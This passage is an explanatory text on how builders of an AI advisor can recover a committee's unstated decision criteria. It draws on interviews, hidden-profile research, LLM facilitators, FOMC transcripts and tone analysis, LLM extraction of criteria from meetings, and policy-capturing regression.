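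For example, suppose an advisor has four equally likely accounts of how the invented committee decides, or 2 bits of entropy. All four predict that members will say yes to "Do you value original work?", so the advisor learns nothing by asking it. The advisor could instead ask members to choose between a brilliant project run by one person and a duller one run by a team. If two accounts predict each choice, the answer will rule out two of the four and provide 1 bit of information.

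*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents an interviewer for investors along these lines. It keeps 200 possible sets of weights and calculates how each would rank the available portfolios. It favours questions that should reduce uncertainty about the ranking, so it asks few questions about differences that would not affect its advice. Its questions include choices between two portfolios, comparisons of two criteria and checks for firm rules. Its initial assumptions about different kinds of investor come from a large American survey.

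The researchers tested GUIDE on five simulated investors with hidden weights, using 75 portfolios, 15 questions per interview and 50 runs for each investor. They measured regret, which is how much less the investor valued the recommended portfolio than the best one available. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90 per cent below either of them.

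Part of this lead may come from the language models, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 while the earlier systems used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The gap was narrower when both models interviewed the investors without GUIDE's calculations. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was only competitive for the others. For those same two investors, its recommendations became less stable later in the interview, and a version that asked only for choices between two portfolios ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues think some late questions looked informative but disturbed estimates that were already good, so their remedy is to stop the interview once the ranking settles.

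GUIDE has not yet been tested with people. The simulated investors used in its tests valued portfolios by adding up weighted features, much as GUIDE assumes, and their weights never changed during the interview. Real people may still be forming their preferences as they answer.

The calculation also covers only criteria that the system already represents. GUIDE can propose new criteria during an interview, but it accepts them only if it can link them to recorded features of the options. If the invented committee's files do not record who could take over a project, such a system could not add dependence on one person to its criteria, however well it chose its questions. Someone would first have to notice the pattern, perhaps in a member's unprompted remark to a colleague.

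## What a discussion record keeps and loses

A discussion record is a transcript, set of minutes, message thread or recording of people deliberating. It may already contain a new criterion that an interviewer would have to hope a member mentions. But the amount members talk about a criterion is a poor measure of its weight, so counting mentions fails even if a language model reads the record without error.

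People talk about what they disagree on, which need not be what matters most to the decision. Suppose the invented grant committee marks proposals out of ten. All five members see at once that a proposal depends entirely on its applicant, and each takes off three marks without saying so. They then argue for twenty minutes about whether the idea is original enough for one extra mark. The transcript includes the argument about originality but nothing about the dependence on the applicant, which made three times as much difference to the marks.

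### How a meeting becomes a record

A discussion record is most likely to omit the points on which members agree. If all five committee members dislike a proposal, they can reject it in two minutes and give hardly any reasons. They spend most of their time on close cases, where the reasons they give are often tie-breakers between proposals that have already met the committee's more basic requirements.

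Even a perfect transcript can also mislead a builder about why members voted as they did, because members choose their words for whoever might be listening. A member who distrusts an applicant may talk about "the timeline" instead. A chair who expects an appeal may cite a published criterion for every refusal, whether or not it affected anyone's vote.

Converting speech to text removes tone of voice, so "That's ambitious" could be praise or sarcasm. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a member who says nothing about a proposal may agree with the others, have given up arguing or have left the room.

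Minutes lose more than transcripts because their purpose is to record what the committee decided, not how it reached the decision. An hour of argument may appear only as "The committee discussed the proposal and declined to fund it." Message threads preserve the exact words and often include second thoughts that members had between meetings, but they don't include the phone call that settled the matter.

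| Record | What it usually keeps | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Decisions and the main reasons for them | Who said what, abandoned arguments, exact wording |
| Transcript | Wording, speakers and the order of remarks | Tone, gestures, conversations outside the meeting |
| Audio recording | All of that, plus tone and pauses | Gestures, conversations outside the meeting |
| Message thread | Wording, times and who replied to whom | Calls, meetings in person, whether a silent member read the messages |

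### Information that only one member has

Even a full recording of a discussion covers only what group members bring up, and they tend to bring up what the whole group already knows. Psychologists study this tendency with hidden profiles, tasks where the best option looks inferior to each member but would look superior if they pooled their information.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each profile had 16 items, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so A was the strongest.

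In some groups every member read the full profiles, while in others each member read only part of them, though the members had all the information between them. In one version, each member saw two of A's eight strengths and all four of his weaknesses, but all four of B's strengths and only one of his weaknesses.

Candidate A won in 83 per cent of the 18 groups with full information and 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. The students knew that their colleagues might have different information, but discussion did not correct their impressions of the candidates. In the version that favoured B, 61 per cent of members preferred him before the discussion and 75 per cent afterwards.

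Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People argue for the option they already prefer, so they are less likely to mention facts against it. A fact is also more likely to come up if more people know it. As an illustration, suppose each member who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others. The chance that a fact known to *n* members comes up is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

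If *p* is 0.3, a fact that only one member of the invented committee knows has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the transcript, while a fact that all five know has an 83 per cent chance.

The 1985 experiment tested what members remembered, but later researchers measured the discussions themselves. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009) combined 72 studies of information sharing, covering about 4,800 groups. In the hidden-profile studies, groups discussed a piece of information more when all members already had it. The correlation was 0.69 after correction for measurement error, and it would have been near zero if groups had given equal time to information that only some members had. For tasks without a demonstrably correct answer, such as a grant committee's, the correlation was 0.86, though this figure comes from only four results. Groups shared more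 information when their discussions were structured, for example by an instruction to go through all the information before deciding.

The information that groups discuss most may also do little to improve their decisions. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about information that all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. The shared facts could still have influenced the votes, because every member had read them before the discussion.

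These experiments concern facts about the options, and shared criteria may behave differently from shared facts. Members of the invented committee may repeatedly mention that a project has one researcher, which they can all see in the file, without stating the rule that makes this a problem. They don't need to defend the rule because nobody disputes it. A criterion that only one member applies is probably like a fact that only she knows, in that nobody else will raise it if she doesn't.

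### Language models as facilitators

A facilitator could draw out more of what members know during the discussion. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 281 groups of five people, who had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Together, the 30 available facts favoured Eldoron, but the selection each person received favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, while others received a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or the language model GPT-4o as facilitator. The model, which did not have the facts, posted at least every 90 seconds to summarise the discussion and encourage everyone to contribute.

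Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 per cent of the unaided groups. But 23 per cent of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 per cent of the unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An advisor that read the transcripts and gave every point equal weight would have mispredicted many of the groups' choices. If each group had added up the advantages and disadvantages it mentioned, 63 per cent of the GPT-4o groups would have picked Eldoron. Across all the groups, a point in Myloria's favour was much more strongly associated with the choice between the two cities than a point in Eldoron's favour. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people's initial preference for Myloria may have affected how they used what they heard.

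*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better decisions in a study of 138 groups of three, who chose between candidates for a faculty post. The facilitator was GPT-5, a later model that also lacked the candidates' details. It intervened only when it judged that a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument for a different candidate would help. It wrote to the whole group in one condition and privately to each member in another. In both conditions, all three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of groups, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without a facilitator.

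When GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one of them had known, up from 1.7 without help. When it wrote to members privately, they did not reliably reveal more of these facts, but they repeated common knowledge about half as often. Both approaches led to nearly 60 per cent more messages of agreement. Groups still sent about as many messages overall, and the most talkative members dominated about as much.

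Part of the improvement may have come from greater agreement, because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. Their task may also have been easier, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, whereas everyone in the city experiment had reason to favour Myloria. The trials also used different models and rules for when to intervene, so we can't tell from them why only one improved decisions.

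Both tasks had a right answer, and the participants did not know each other. A grant committee's members do know each other, and their decisions have no right answer, so a facilitator might not help them decide. The GPT-4o groups made no better decisions, but they left a fuller record of what their members knew, so a facilitator could still be useful to the builders.

### What publication did to the FOMC's discussions

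The best evidence on how an audience changes a discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, taped the committee's meetings to help them write minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the archives held transcripts of the meetings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and all future ones after a five-year delay. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought the meetings were private with what they said when they knew the transcripts would be published.

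Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would discourage members from airing half-formed ideas. To test this, Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), examined how members responded to his interest rate proposals between 1989 and 1997. Greenspan stated his proposal first, then asked the others for their views before the vote. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement, even when the researchers accounted for economic conditions and inflation forecasts.

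Their votes, which were public both before and after 1993, did not change in the same way. After publication began, members became less likely to object in the discussion and then vote with Greenspan. A reader of the later transcripts could therefore mistake a change in what members were willing to say for a change in what they thought. Meade and Stasavage also note that members gave more prepared statements, made fewer off-the-cuff remarks, and interrupted each other less often.

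In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software that sorts text into topics to study these changes in more detail. They found that meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. But the economy was changing too, which could also have affected what members discussed, so they compared newer members with experienced ones, who should have had less need to prove themselves to outsiders.

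After 1993, newer members changed more than experienced ones. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, they used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. In the less scripted discussion of the interest rate decision, they interrupted less, covered a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as better preparation in the first discussion and more conformity in the second.

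They also found that newer members had more influence on the topics that their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, went on to discuss. They concluded that the gain in preparation was probably at least as important as the increase in conformity. However, they inferred preparation from the way members spoke, and members can influence the topics of a discussion without improving its decisions. Prepared remarks give an advisor's builders a fuller explanation of a member's reasons, but they contain only the reasons that she is happy for others to read.

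Some disagreements may no longer be voiced in the recorded meetings. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the Federal Reserve's governors, who sit on its board in Washington, cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013. Only four of the 76 dissents that FOMC members cast from 1994 to 2013 came from governors. The article argues that governors settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the recorded meeting. The timing is consistent with an effect of publication, but other changes at the Federal Reserve could also explain the drop in governors' dissents, and Meade and Stasavage found no effect of publication on votes up to 1997.

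Members became more guarded despite the long delay before publication. In practice, the public has to wait six years for many of the transcripts, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*. The invented committee might therefore gain little candour by promising to keep its recordings from applicants for a few years. The builders should find out when members learned that applicants could ask to hear the recordings, and analyse the meetings before and after that date separately. They should do the same for the date when members learn that the recordings will be used to build an AI advisor, since that could also affect what they say.

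### Why records are still worth having

Interviews about past cases rely on memory, and making a decision can change what people remember. Stasser and Titus found that members of groups with divided information recalled more of the winner's strengths after the discussion than before it, although most had already read about those strengths. Members of groups with full information recalled fewer of the winner's weaknesses afterward. A transcript still contains the objections that members may have forgotten.

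A discussion record also shows when people change their minds. Suppose a member of the invented committee opposes a project until a colleague points out that the applicant has trained a deputy, then supports it. Minutes that gave only the final vote would omit this exchange, which connects a criterion to a change in her judgement and so is better evidence of weight than repeated mentions of novelty. She may have had other reasons for giving way, such as fatigue, but the builders can use matched proposals to test whether the deputy changed her mind.

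Records also cover far more cases than anyone could remember. The published FOMC transcripts go back to 1978, and economists have used some of them to estimate the inflation rate the committee was aiming for. In the invented committee's recordings, the builders might find a project that members turned down three years ago because a company owned the data. Nobody would think to mention it in an interview, but an interviewer who knew about it could ask the members to go through the case again.

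### What a useful record includes

A committee can make its future records more informative without writing down every word. The most valuable addition is probably each member's mark from before the discussion. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the winner had started with the most support, or tied for it, in 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision. Initial marks can therefore reveal preferences that members don't explain in the discussion, and they also show who changed their mind.

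The record should include the options that the committee rejected, even those it dismissed in a sentence, because each rejection shows something the committee will not accept. It should also note who was silent and what everyone assumed. The table shows a possible note on another proposal to the invented committee, this one for a river insect survey led by one researcher.

| What to record | Invented example |
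|---|---|
| Marks before discussion | 8, 7, 5, 4, 4 |
| Marks after discussion | 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 |
| What changed a mark | Two members lowered theirs on hearing that nobody else could identify the insects |
| Options rejected | A one-year pilot, because the survey needs at least three summers |
| Who was silent | One member gave no view on staffing |
| Taken as given | The grant cannot pay for a permanent post |
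| Who may see the record | The applicant, on request |

Members' unstated assumptions are the hardest things to record, because the note-taker may share them. Someone new to the committee is more likely to notice them, and can end each item by asking what would have ruled the proposal out immediately. It may be better to approach silent members privately after the meeting. When GPT-4o called on people in front of their group, some said it helped them contribute, but one felt pressured and singled out.

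## Recovering criteria from what was said in meetings

Builders with a long record of discussions can use software to search it for criteria. Some programs measure how unhappy members sound, so that builders can work out what makes them unhappier. Others pick out the passages where members give reasons. Economists have done the most to develop the analysis of tone, using transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC).

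### The Federal Reserve's unannounced inflation target

The FOMC first announced an inflation target, 2 per cent, in January 2012. In *Taking the Fed at its Word*, Shapiro and Wilson (2022) estimated from members' language that the committee's target between 2000 and 2011 was about 1.5 per cent. Many economists assume instead that it had been aiming for 2 per cent for years before the announcement.

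Inflation averaged 1.8 per cent over those years, which is slightly too low for a committee that wants 2 per cent but too high for one that wants 1.5. Central banks raise interest rates to bring inflation down, so an advisor built on the usual assumption that the committee wants 2 per cent could have recommended lower rates when members wanted higher ones.

Economists more often infer a central bank's aims from the interest rates it sets. But those rates also depend on how the bank's officials think the economy works, so the same decisions can fit different aims. And from the end of 2008, the FOMC's rate was close to zero, so economists could no longer tell from its decisions how much lower members wanted it. Shapiro and Wilson relied on members' tone instead, assuming that they sound more negative when they are less satisfied with the economy.

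#### How tone gives a target

In the working-paper version, Shapiro and Wilson (2021) first split the transcripts by speaker. They removed very short remarks, remarks with no economic terms and everything said by the committee's staff. They then counted each member's positive and negative words at each meeting, using lists that other researchers had compiled for financial texts. The tone score was the share of negative words minus the share of positive ones, so a higher score means a more negative tone. This produced 1,676 scores for 2000 to 2011.

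For inflation, they used the forecasts that staff prepared before each meeting, averaged over the current quarter and the next. Members had these figures in front of them, and the discussion could not have influenced the forecasts.

The next step was to assume that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between inflation, π, and an unstated target, π*. Missing the target by one point is then four times as bad as missing it by half a point, and it makes no difference whether inflation is too high or too low. With *c* for a member's usual tone, since some people always sound gloomier than others, this gives

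tone = *c* + *b*₂(π − π*)²

Multiplying out the bracket gives

tone = (*c* + *b*₂π*²) − 2*b*₂π*π + *b*₂π²

Nobody can observe π*, but anyone with the tone scores and the forecasts can find the curve that fits them best:

tone = *a* + *b*₁π + *b*₂π²

The two equations match if *b*₁ = −2*b*₂π*, so the target is

π* = −*b*₁ / (2*b*₂)

The target is the bottom of a U-shaped curve, the inflation rate at which members sound least negative. For example, if *b*₁ is −3 and *b*₂ is 1, the target is 3/2, or 1.5 per cent. Inflation at that rate lowers the tone score by 2.25, while inflation of 1 or 2 per cent lowers it by only 2, so members sound slightly more negative on either side of the target.

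#### The estimates

Shapiro and Wilson fitted this curve four times, taking different economic conditions into account each time.

| Other conditions taken into account | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Estimated target (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.145 | 0.458 | 1.25 | 0.76 to 1.74 |
| Unemployment | −0.697 | 0.384 | 0.91 | −0.02 to 1.83 |
| Economic growth | −1.066 | 0.367 | 1.45 | 1.13 to 1.78 |
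| Unemployment, growth and financial markets | −1.720 | 0.508 | 1.69 | 1.49 to 1.89 |

They also tried a V-shaped curve, in which dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance from the target. It fitted slightly better and, with all the other conditions included, gave a target of 1.55 per cent, with an interval from 1.3 to 1.8. The headline figure of about 1.5 per cent summarises the full set of results. All the intervals are below 2 per cent, but the estimates range from 0.9 to 1.7, so the evidence that the target was below 2 per cent is stronger than the evidence that it was 1.5.

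Counting words is a crude way to measure tone. When 14 research assistants rated the tone of 182 of the texts, the rank correlation between their ratings and the word counts was only 0.40. The phrase "inflation declined last month" counts as negative because "declined" is on the negative list, although it may be good news. Removing factual phrases like this left the estimated target at 1.55. Random errors in the scores should largely cancel out over 1,676 texts, but an error that rose and fell with inflation would not.

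### Checks on the estimate

Shapiro and Wilson compared their result with several other kinds of evidence, beginning with what members had openly said they wanted. They searched the transcripts for phrases such as "inflation goal" and found 58 statements in which a member named a preferred inflation rate. Twenty were for 1.5 per cent, 27 for 2 per cent, nine for something in between and two for 1 per cent.

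The total does not show how members' preferences changed over time. Nobody asked for 2 per cent before 2007. When the chairman asked members for their views in March 2007, two preferred 1 per cent, four preferred 1.5, three preferred a figure between 1.5 and 2, and one preferred 2. By January 2009, during a severe recession, seven of the ten who named a figure wanted 2 per cent. An estimate of 1.5 per cent for the whole period is therefore an average of preferences that were changing.

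They next estimated separate targets for members who had named different figures. The estimate was 2.25 per cent for those who had asked for 2 per cent, and 1.36 per cent for those who had asked for less. These estimates are in the right order, although the first group was small and its interval ran from 1.5 to 3 per cent. Members who had never named a figure accounted for about half of the scores, and their estimated target was 1.55 per cent. An advisor's builders would find this last result the most useful because it concerns people who had not said what they wanted, but that also means nobody can check it against a statement.

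A third check used the committee's decisions. A central bank should raise interest rates when inflation is above its target. Shapiro and Wilson fitted a standard formula for interest rates to the years 2000 to 2008, once with a target of 1.5 per cent and once with 2 per cent. With 1.5, the formula fitted the actual rates better and the committee appeared to respond to high inflation as expected, whereas with 2 it appeared hardly to respond. This supports 1.5 over 2, but they did not try every possible target, so another might have fitted better still.

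The last check applied the method to minutes from 2012 to 2019, after the committee had announced its target of 2 per cent. The estimated target rose, as it should have, from 1.55 per cent for the 2000 to 2011 minutes to 2.01 per cent for the later ones. But the interval for the later period ran from 1.43 to 2.43 per cent, so the minutes alone could not have ruled out a target of 1.5 per cent.

The method can't identify a preferred level of inflation that the committee has never experienced. This is partly why Shapiro and Wilson used minutes for the later years, since the transcripts then available ended in 2015 and forecast inflation had stayed below 1.8 per cent from 2012 until then. Similarly, if the invented grant committee had never received a proposal from a team of more than three, its recordings could not show whether it would like a team of six.

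Members' public speeches implied a different target, slightly above 2 per cent. Shapiro and Wilson suggest that officials may express less concern about inflation in public than in private. Builders who had only the speeches would have inferred a target close to the one outsiders already assumed. The transcripts may not be fully candid either, since members spoke more guardedly once they knew the public would eventually read them.

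### Unannounced but not tacit

FOMC members could state their inflation target. In January 2006, Michael Moskow, president of the Chicago Fed, told colleagues that the centre of "our comfort zone" was 1.5 per cent. That September, the chairman, Ben Bernanke, joked about the committee's "1.5 percent goal". At the same meeting, William Poole of the St. Louis Fed reported that Wall Street economists did not believe the committee was really aiming for 1 to 2 per cent.

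The target was therefore unannounced but not tacit. Anyone with access to the transcripts could have found it with a text search, as Shapiro and Wilson did for their first check. This case tests the method well because the answer was available from another source, but it doesn't show that the method can recover a preference that members can't state. The method might be able to, because a person's tone could change in response to a feature she can't name. Builders would then have to check the result against her decisions, since they would have no statements to compare it with.

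### Whether members cared about stock prices

Shapiro and Wilson found that FOMC members sounded happier when the economy was growing faster and when share prices had risen over the previous three months. Slack in the economy, meaning idle workers and factories, had little effect on their tone, though economists usually assume that a central bank wants little slack and inflation near its target.

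This may be because members cared about growth and share prices in themselves, or because they treated them as signs of future slack. Shapiro and Wilson don't take a firm position, though they see some evidence that growth mattered in itself. Growth had a stronger effect on tone than slack did, even when they used forecasts for up to a year ahead. The committee's published instructions from 1991 to 2009 also mentioned output growth and financial conditions but not unemployment.

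A third possibility is that members use more negative words when the market falls only because they have more bad news to report. Removing factual phrases hardly changed the link between share prices and tone, which counts against this explanation. But members could still sound gloomy about a fall in the market without wanting the committee to respond.

An advisor would give different advice depending on which explanation is right. Suppose share prices fall sharply but every forecast of growth and employment stays the same. Members who care about share prices for their own sake have a reason to cut interest rates, but members who use them only as a warning should find the unchanged forecasts reassuring.

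The builders face the same problem if the invented committee's one-person projects are also its cheapest, because its members could be objecting to either feature. More recordings of similar proposals will not show which, so the builders need a proposal with only one of the features, such as a project with a single salary and an unpaid partner who can take over.

### Using tone with a smaller committee

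Builders could score the tone of the invented committee's remarks about each proposal and compare it with the number of people able to run the project. They would have much less data than Shapiro and Wilson, whose scores came from about a hundred meetings, because the committee has discussed only 40 proposals. Those proposals also differ in many ways besides staffing.

A U-shaped curve makes sense for inflation, which can be too high or too low, but a grant committee may just want at least two people on a team and not mind whether there are three or eight. Fitting the curve to the committee's remarks could still produce an ideal team size, and the advisor would then mark down larger teams for no reason.

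Tone also shows only the dissatisfaction that members voice, so it would miss the marks they silently take off a one-person project. And the builders have to choose which features to compare with tone. Shapiro and Wilson already knew that inflation mattered to the FOMC and wanted to know which level it preferred. But builders who have never thought of staffing would leave it out of the calculation, so they need a way to find new criteria in the text.

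### Extracting criteria from transcripts

Early programs for analysing meetings looked for decisions rather than the reasons behind them. *Decision Conversations Decoded* (Deleris, Ganguly and colleagues, 2018) describes two such projects from 2007 and 2008. In the later one, researchers labelled remarks by their role in reaching a decision, such as raising a topic, proposing a solution or agreeing to it, and trained software to recognise each role. A program like this can help builders find the part of a two-hour recording where a decision was made, but they still have to work out why the group made it.

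Deleris and colleagues at IBM wanted to extract the actual options and criteria. They marked every phrase that expressed an option or a criterion in transcripts of meetings about the design of a remote control. They then trained several kinds of software on 80 per cent of the sentences and tested each on the rest. Their complete system was also meant to group similar criteria, record who had raised each one and show how that person felt about it.

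For criteria, the best program had a precision of 0.74, so people had also marked about three-quarters of the words it marked. Its recall was 0.34, so it found only about a third of the words people had marked. It did somewhat better at finding options, with a recall of 0.47. For an advisor, poor recall is the more serious fault, because a committee can easily strike a wrong criterion from a list but may not notice that one is missing. Even a program with perfect recall would find only the criteria that a careful reader could find in the transcript.

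#### Extraction with a language model

Modern language models can follow a conversation far better than the software of 2018 could. Convictional, which offers an AI meeting assistant, describes using a language model to extract decisions from transcripts of its own meetings. At first, its engineers gave the model a whole transcript and asked for every decision, along with the options, the criteria and any observations that could have influenced the choice. The model found only one or two decisions in an hour of technical discussion, and many of the options it listed were as vague as "implement caching" or "don't implement caching".

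The engineers then divided the work into steps. They numbered the lines of each transcript and split it into sections of eight or nine pages. The model looked for decisions in each section and noted the relevant line numbers. It then reread only those lines to find the options and criteria, merged duplicates such as "user experience" and "ease of use", and identified the option the group had chosen. Convictional says that splitting up the transcripts helped the model find three to five times as many decisions, with more specific options and criteria.

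People who had attended the meetings checked the results against their memory. They confirmed that the extracted decisions were real, but Convictional gives no accuracy rate and says the sample was small. Memory is also a poor standard, because attendees who have forgotten a criterion can't notice that the model missed it. The company's own example of why the software is needed is a meeting whose criteria nobody could remember two weeks later.

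The line numbers are worth copying however accurate the system is, because they let a committee member trace a criterion such as "values institutional support" back to the original remark and check whether the speaker meant that.

### Tracing why people changed their votes

A list of criteria doesn't show which of them affected anyone's decision. A change of vote is better evidence, if the record also shows what happened between the votes. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, looked for such evidence in a three-day assembly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nineteen undergraduate delegates discussed how to make the university more sustainable, met experts and voted on recommendations. Everyone wore a microphone, which produced more than 40 hours of audio and 34 transcripts.

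The researchers then built a profile of each delegate. For each of many recommendations, they had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, read the transcripts ten remarks at a time. It picked out every remark that revealed the delegate's view of the recommendation, including replies to other people, and explained why it chose each one. The resulting quotations, kept in order, showed what the delegate thought about each subject and when.

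One profile records a delegate's changing views on whether MIT should sell its fossil fuel investments. On the first day, the delegate favoured selling them slowly, to protect funding for climate research and poorer students. On the second, the delegate said the proposal would raise awareness even if it made little difference to the university's finances, and voted for it. On the third, an expert explained that these investments were a tiny part of the total and that selling them would be difficult. The delegate said this had "kind of flipped my perspective" and changed their vote to neutral.

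This delegate still liked the principle but had come to doubt that the proposal was worth the trouble. An advisor that learned only from the final vote might mistakenly conclude that the delegate didn't care about fossil fuels. With the profile, it could predict that the delegate would support a symbolic measure that was easy to carry out.

Six other delegates withdrew their support, so the proposal fell below the 80 per cent it needed. Three said their opinion had changed. The other three said the assembly's central question had affected how they voted, which suggests they had a different view of what the vote was for. One delegate's explanation therefore can't be assumed to apply to the whole group.

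Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked whether o3-mini had selected relevant remarks by reading some conversations in full, and they revised their instructions several times. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet review 60 remarks selected on the fossil-fuel proposal, and it estimated that about 5 per cent were irrelevant. This estimate comes from a single model and covers a single topic, and the instructions were later improved. The errors the researchers found themselves included a delegate's question about whether anyone had written down "the divestment stuff", which reveals no opinion.

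A relevant quotation also may not show why a delegate voted a certain way. In the fossil-fuel case, the researchers already knew that the delegate had changed sides, and people can nearly always find a plausible reason for something they know has happened. The delegate's answers to a post-assembly survey do support the researchers' explanation. A stronger test would be to hide the final votes, have someone predict them from the profiles, and count the errors.

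The study also shows what the written outcome of a discussion leaves out. The model found 488 suggestions in the transcripts, while the delegates passed 16 recommendations. The researchers examined the 100 suggestions that least resembled any recommendation. Thirteen were practical ideas that the delegates had apparently overlooked. Many of the others were statements about how to choose between proposals, such as giving priority to short-term goals. These statements are the closest thing in the transcripts to stated criteria, and builders working from the final recommendations would have missed them.

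### Collecting preferences in private

Analysing a group's conversation involves separating each person's view from what they say to be polite or to end the meeting. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Collective Decision-Making*, Papachristou, Yang and Hsu (2023) avoid this problem by having each member talk to the software alone. In their system for scheduling meetings, a language model chats with each member and summarises that person's preferences in a short list. It then proposes several times that might suit the group, gives reasons, and scores each time against all the lists. Members comment privately on the highest-scoring time, and the process repeats.

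The researchers tested the system on a made-up company whose employees were also language models. Its suggestions satisfied more of the simulated employees' preferences with each round. Human volunteers then gave good ratings to its suggestions and reasons for an invented meeting. But they were rating how the system had handled other people's preferences, which doesn't show that it would have understood the volunteers' own.

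Private conversations could bring out criteria that members withhold from each other. But like interviews, they reveal only what a member says when asked, and they don't show one member's remark changing another's mind, as a discussion record can.

### Linking topics to investment decisions

With enough records, researchers can test whether the subjects people discuss predict what happens next. Lyonnet, Shams and Zhang (2024), in *What Do Early Stage Investors Ask?*, did this with about 6,800 calls in which investors questioned customers, competitors, former executives and other experts about young companies. Its authors label the draft preliminary and incomplete.

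The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to propose topics from a sample of transcripts and combine them into a list of 40. The model then identified the topics of each call and scored how positively people spoke about each topic, from −2 to +2. The researchers then checked whether the company completed a funding deal in the next quarter.

Companies typically had a 7.9 per cent chance of a deal in any quarter. The chance was 11 percentage points higher if an investor had called an expert about the company in the previous quarter. A deal was also 15 per cent more likely when people on the call spoke positively about how well the company's technology would fit with other systems, and 16 per cent more likely when they spoke positively about winning customers.

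Business strategy, product development and the state of the market also took up a good deal of time, but positive or negative talk about them predicted almost nothing. An advisor that weighted criteria by how often investors raised them would have greatly overrated these subjects. It would have been right to give technology a high weight, because technology was both the most common topic and one of the best predictors. Investors may ask about strategy because they expect to, or because they need the background to understand the other answers.

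A topic's weight also varied by company. Talk about technology increased the odds of a deal by up to 9.4 per cent for companies that had raised money only two or three times, but by only 2 per cent for those that had raised it more than 20 times. Lyonnet and colleagues think an expert's view of the technology is more useful when investors have little other information. The invented committee might likewise worry less about a lone applicant who has already completed two of its projects, which a single fixed weight for staffing would not capture.

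These results don't reveal any particular investor's criteria. The researchers recorded whether the company completed a deal, not whether the investor on the call took part in it. They also measured mostly the experts' tone, whereas Shapiro and Wilson measured the decision-makers' own tone. Customers were the most positive experts, and investors may call customers mainly when they are already close to investing. If so, a positive call would be a sign that a deal was coming, not a reason for it.

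### Reading the invented committee's recordings

Only the investor study compares a language model's findings with later decisions, and it does so for a whole market. Deleris and colleagues compared their output with people's markings, Convictional with attendees' memories, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues partly with another model's assessment. A model's list of a committee's criteria is therefore a list of suggestions to test.

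The builders could have a language model go through the invented committee's recordings one proposal at a time and find each remark where someone gives a reason or asks for information, and each remark made just before someone changes a mark. They should keep the exact words beside the model's interpretation, because the two can differ greatly.

| Invented remark | Criterion on a literal reading | What the builders could check |
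|---|---|---|
| "It doesn't feel ready." | The project should be at a later stage | What would have made it feel ready |
| "I'm worried about the timeline." | The schedule should be longer | Whether an extra year would raise her mark |
| "Does anyone else there know how to use it?" | None, because it is only a question | Whether the answer changed anyone's mark |
| "We've been here before." | None | Which earlier proposal she meant, and what happened to it |

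All four remarks could come from the committee's reluctance to depend on one person, although none of them states it. A model given all four remarks might suggest this criterion, but the pattern might not be real, since the remarks also fit a dislike of new instruments. The builders can ask the model to list every plausible explanation and the remarks that count against each one.

The model will recover little about proposals that the members rejected with hardly any discussion. For these, the builders have to compare the files themselves and look for what the rejected projects have in common.

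## Inferring criteria from past decisions

A committee's files list the budget, the staff and the outcome of each past proposal. With enough files, an AI advisor's builders can estimate which features affected the outcomes, whether or not anyone mentioned them. The usual method is policy capturing, which uses many of a person's past judgements to estimate statistically how much weight they give each feature.

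### How policy capturing works

The builders choose features that might matter and code every past case on each of them. For example, they might code a project as 1 if it depends on one person and 0 if it doesn't. They then run a regression, a calculation that finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the judgements. For marks out of ten, the equation is

mark = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

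Each *x* is a feature and each *b* is its weight. If the weight on dependence is −3, one-person projects received three fewer marks, on average, than projects with otherwise identical codes. If the files contain only decisions to fund or refuse, the builders can use logistic regression, in which the same sum gives the logarithm of the odds of funding (the chance of funding divided by the chance of refusal).

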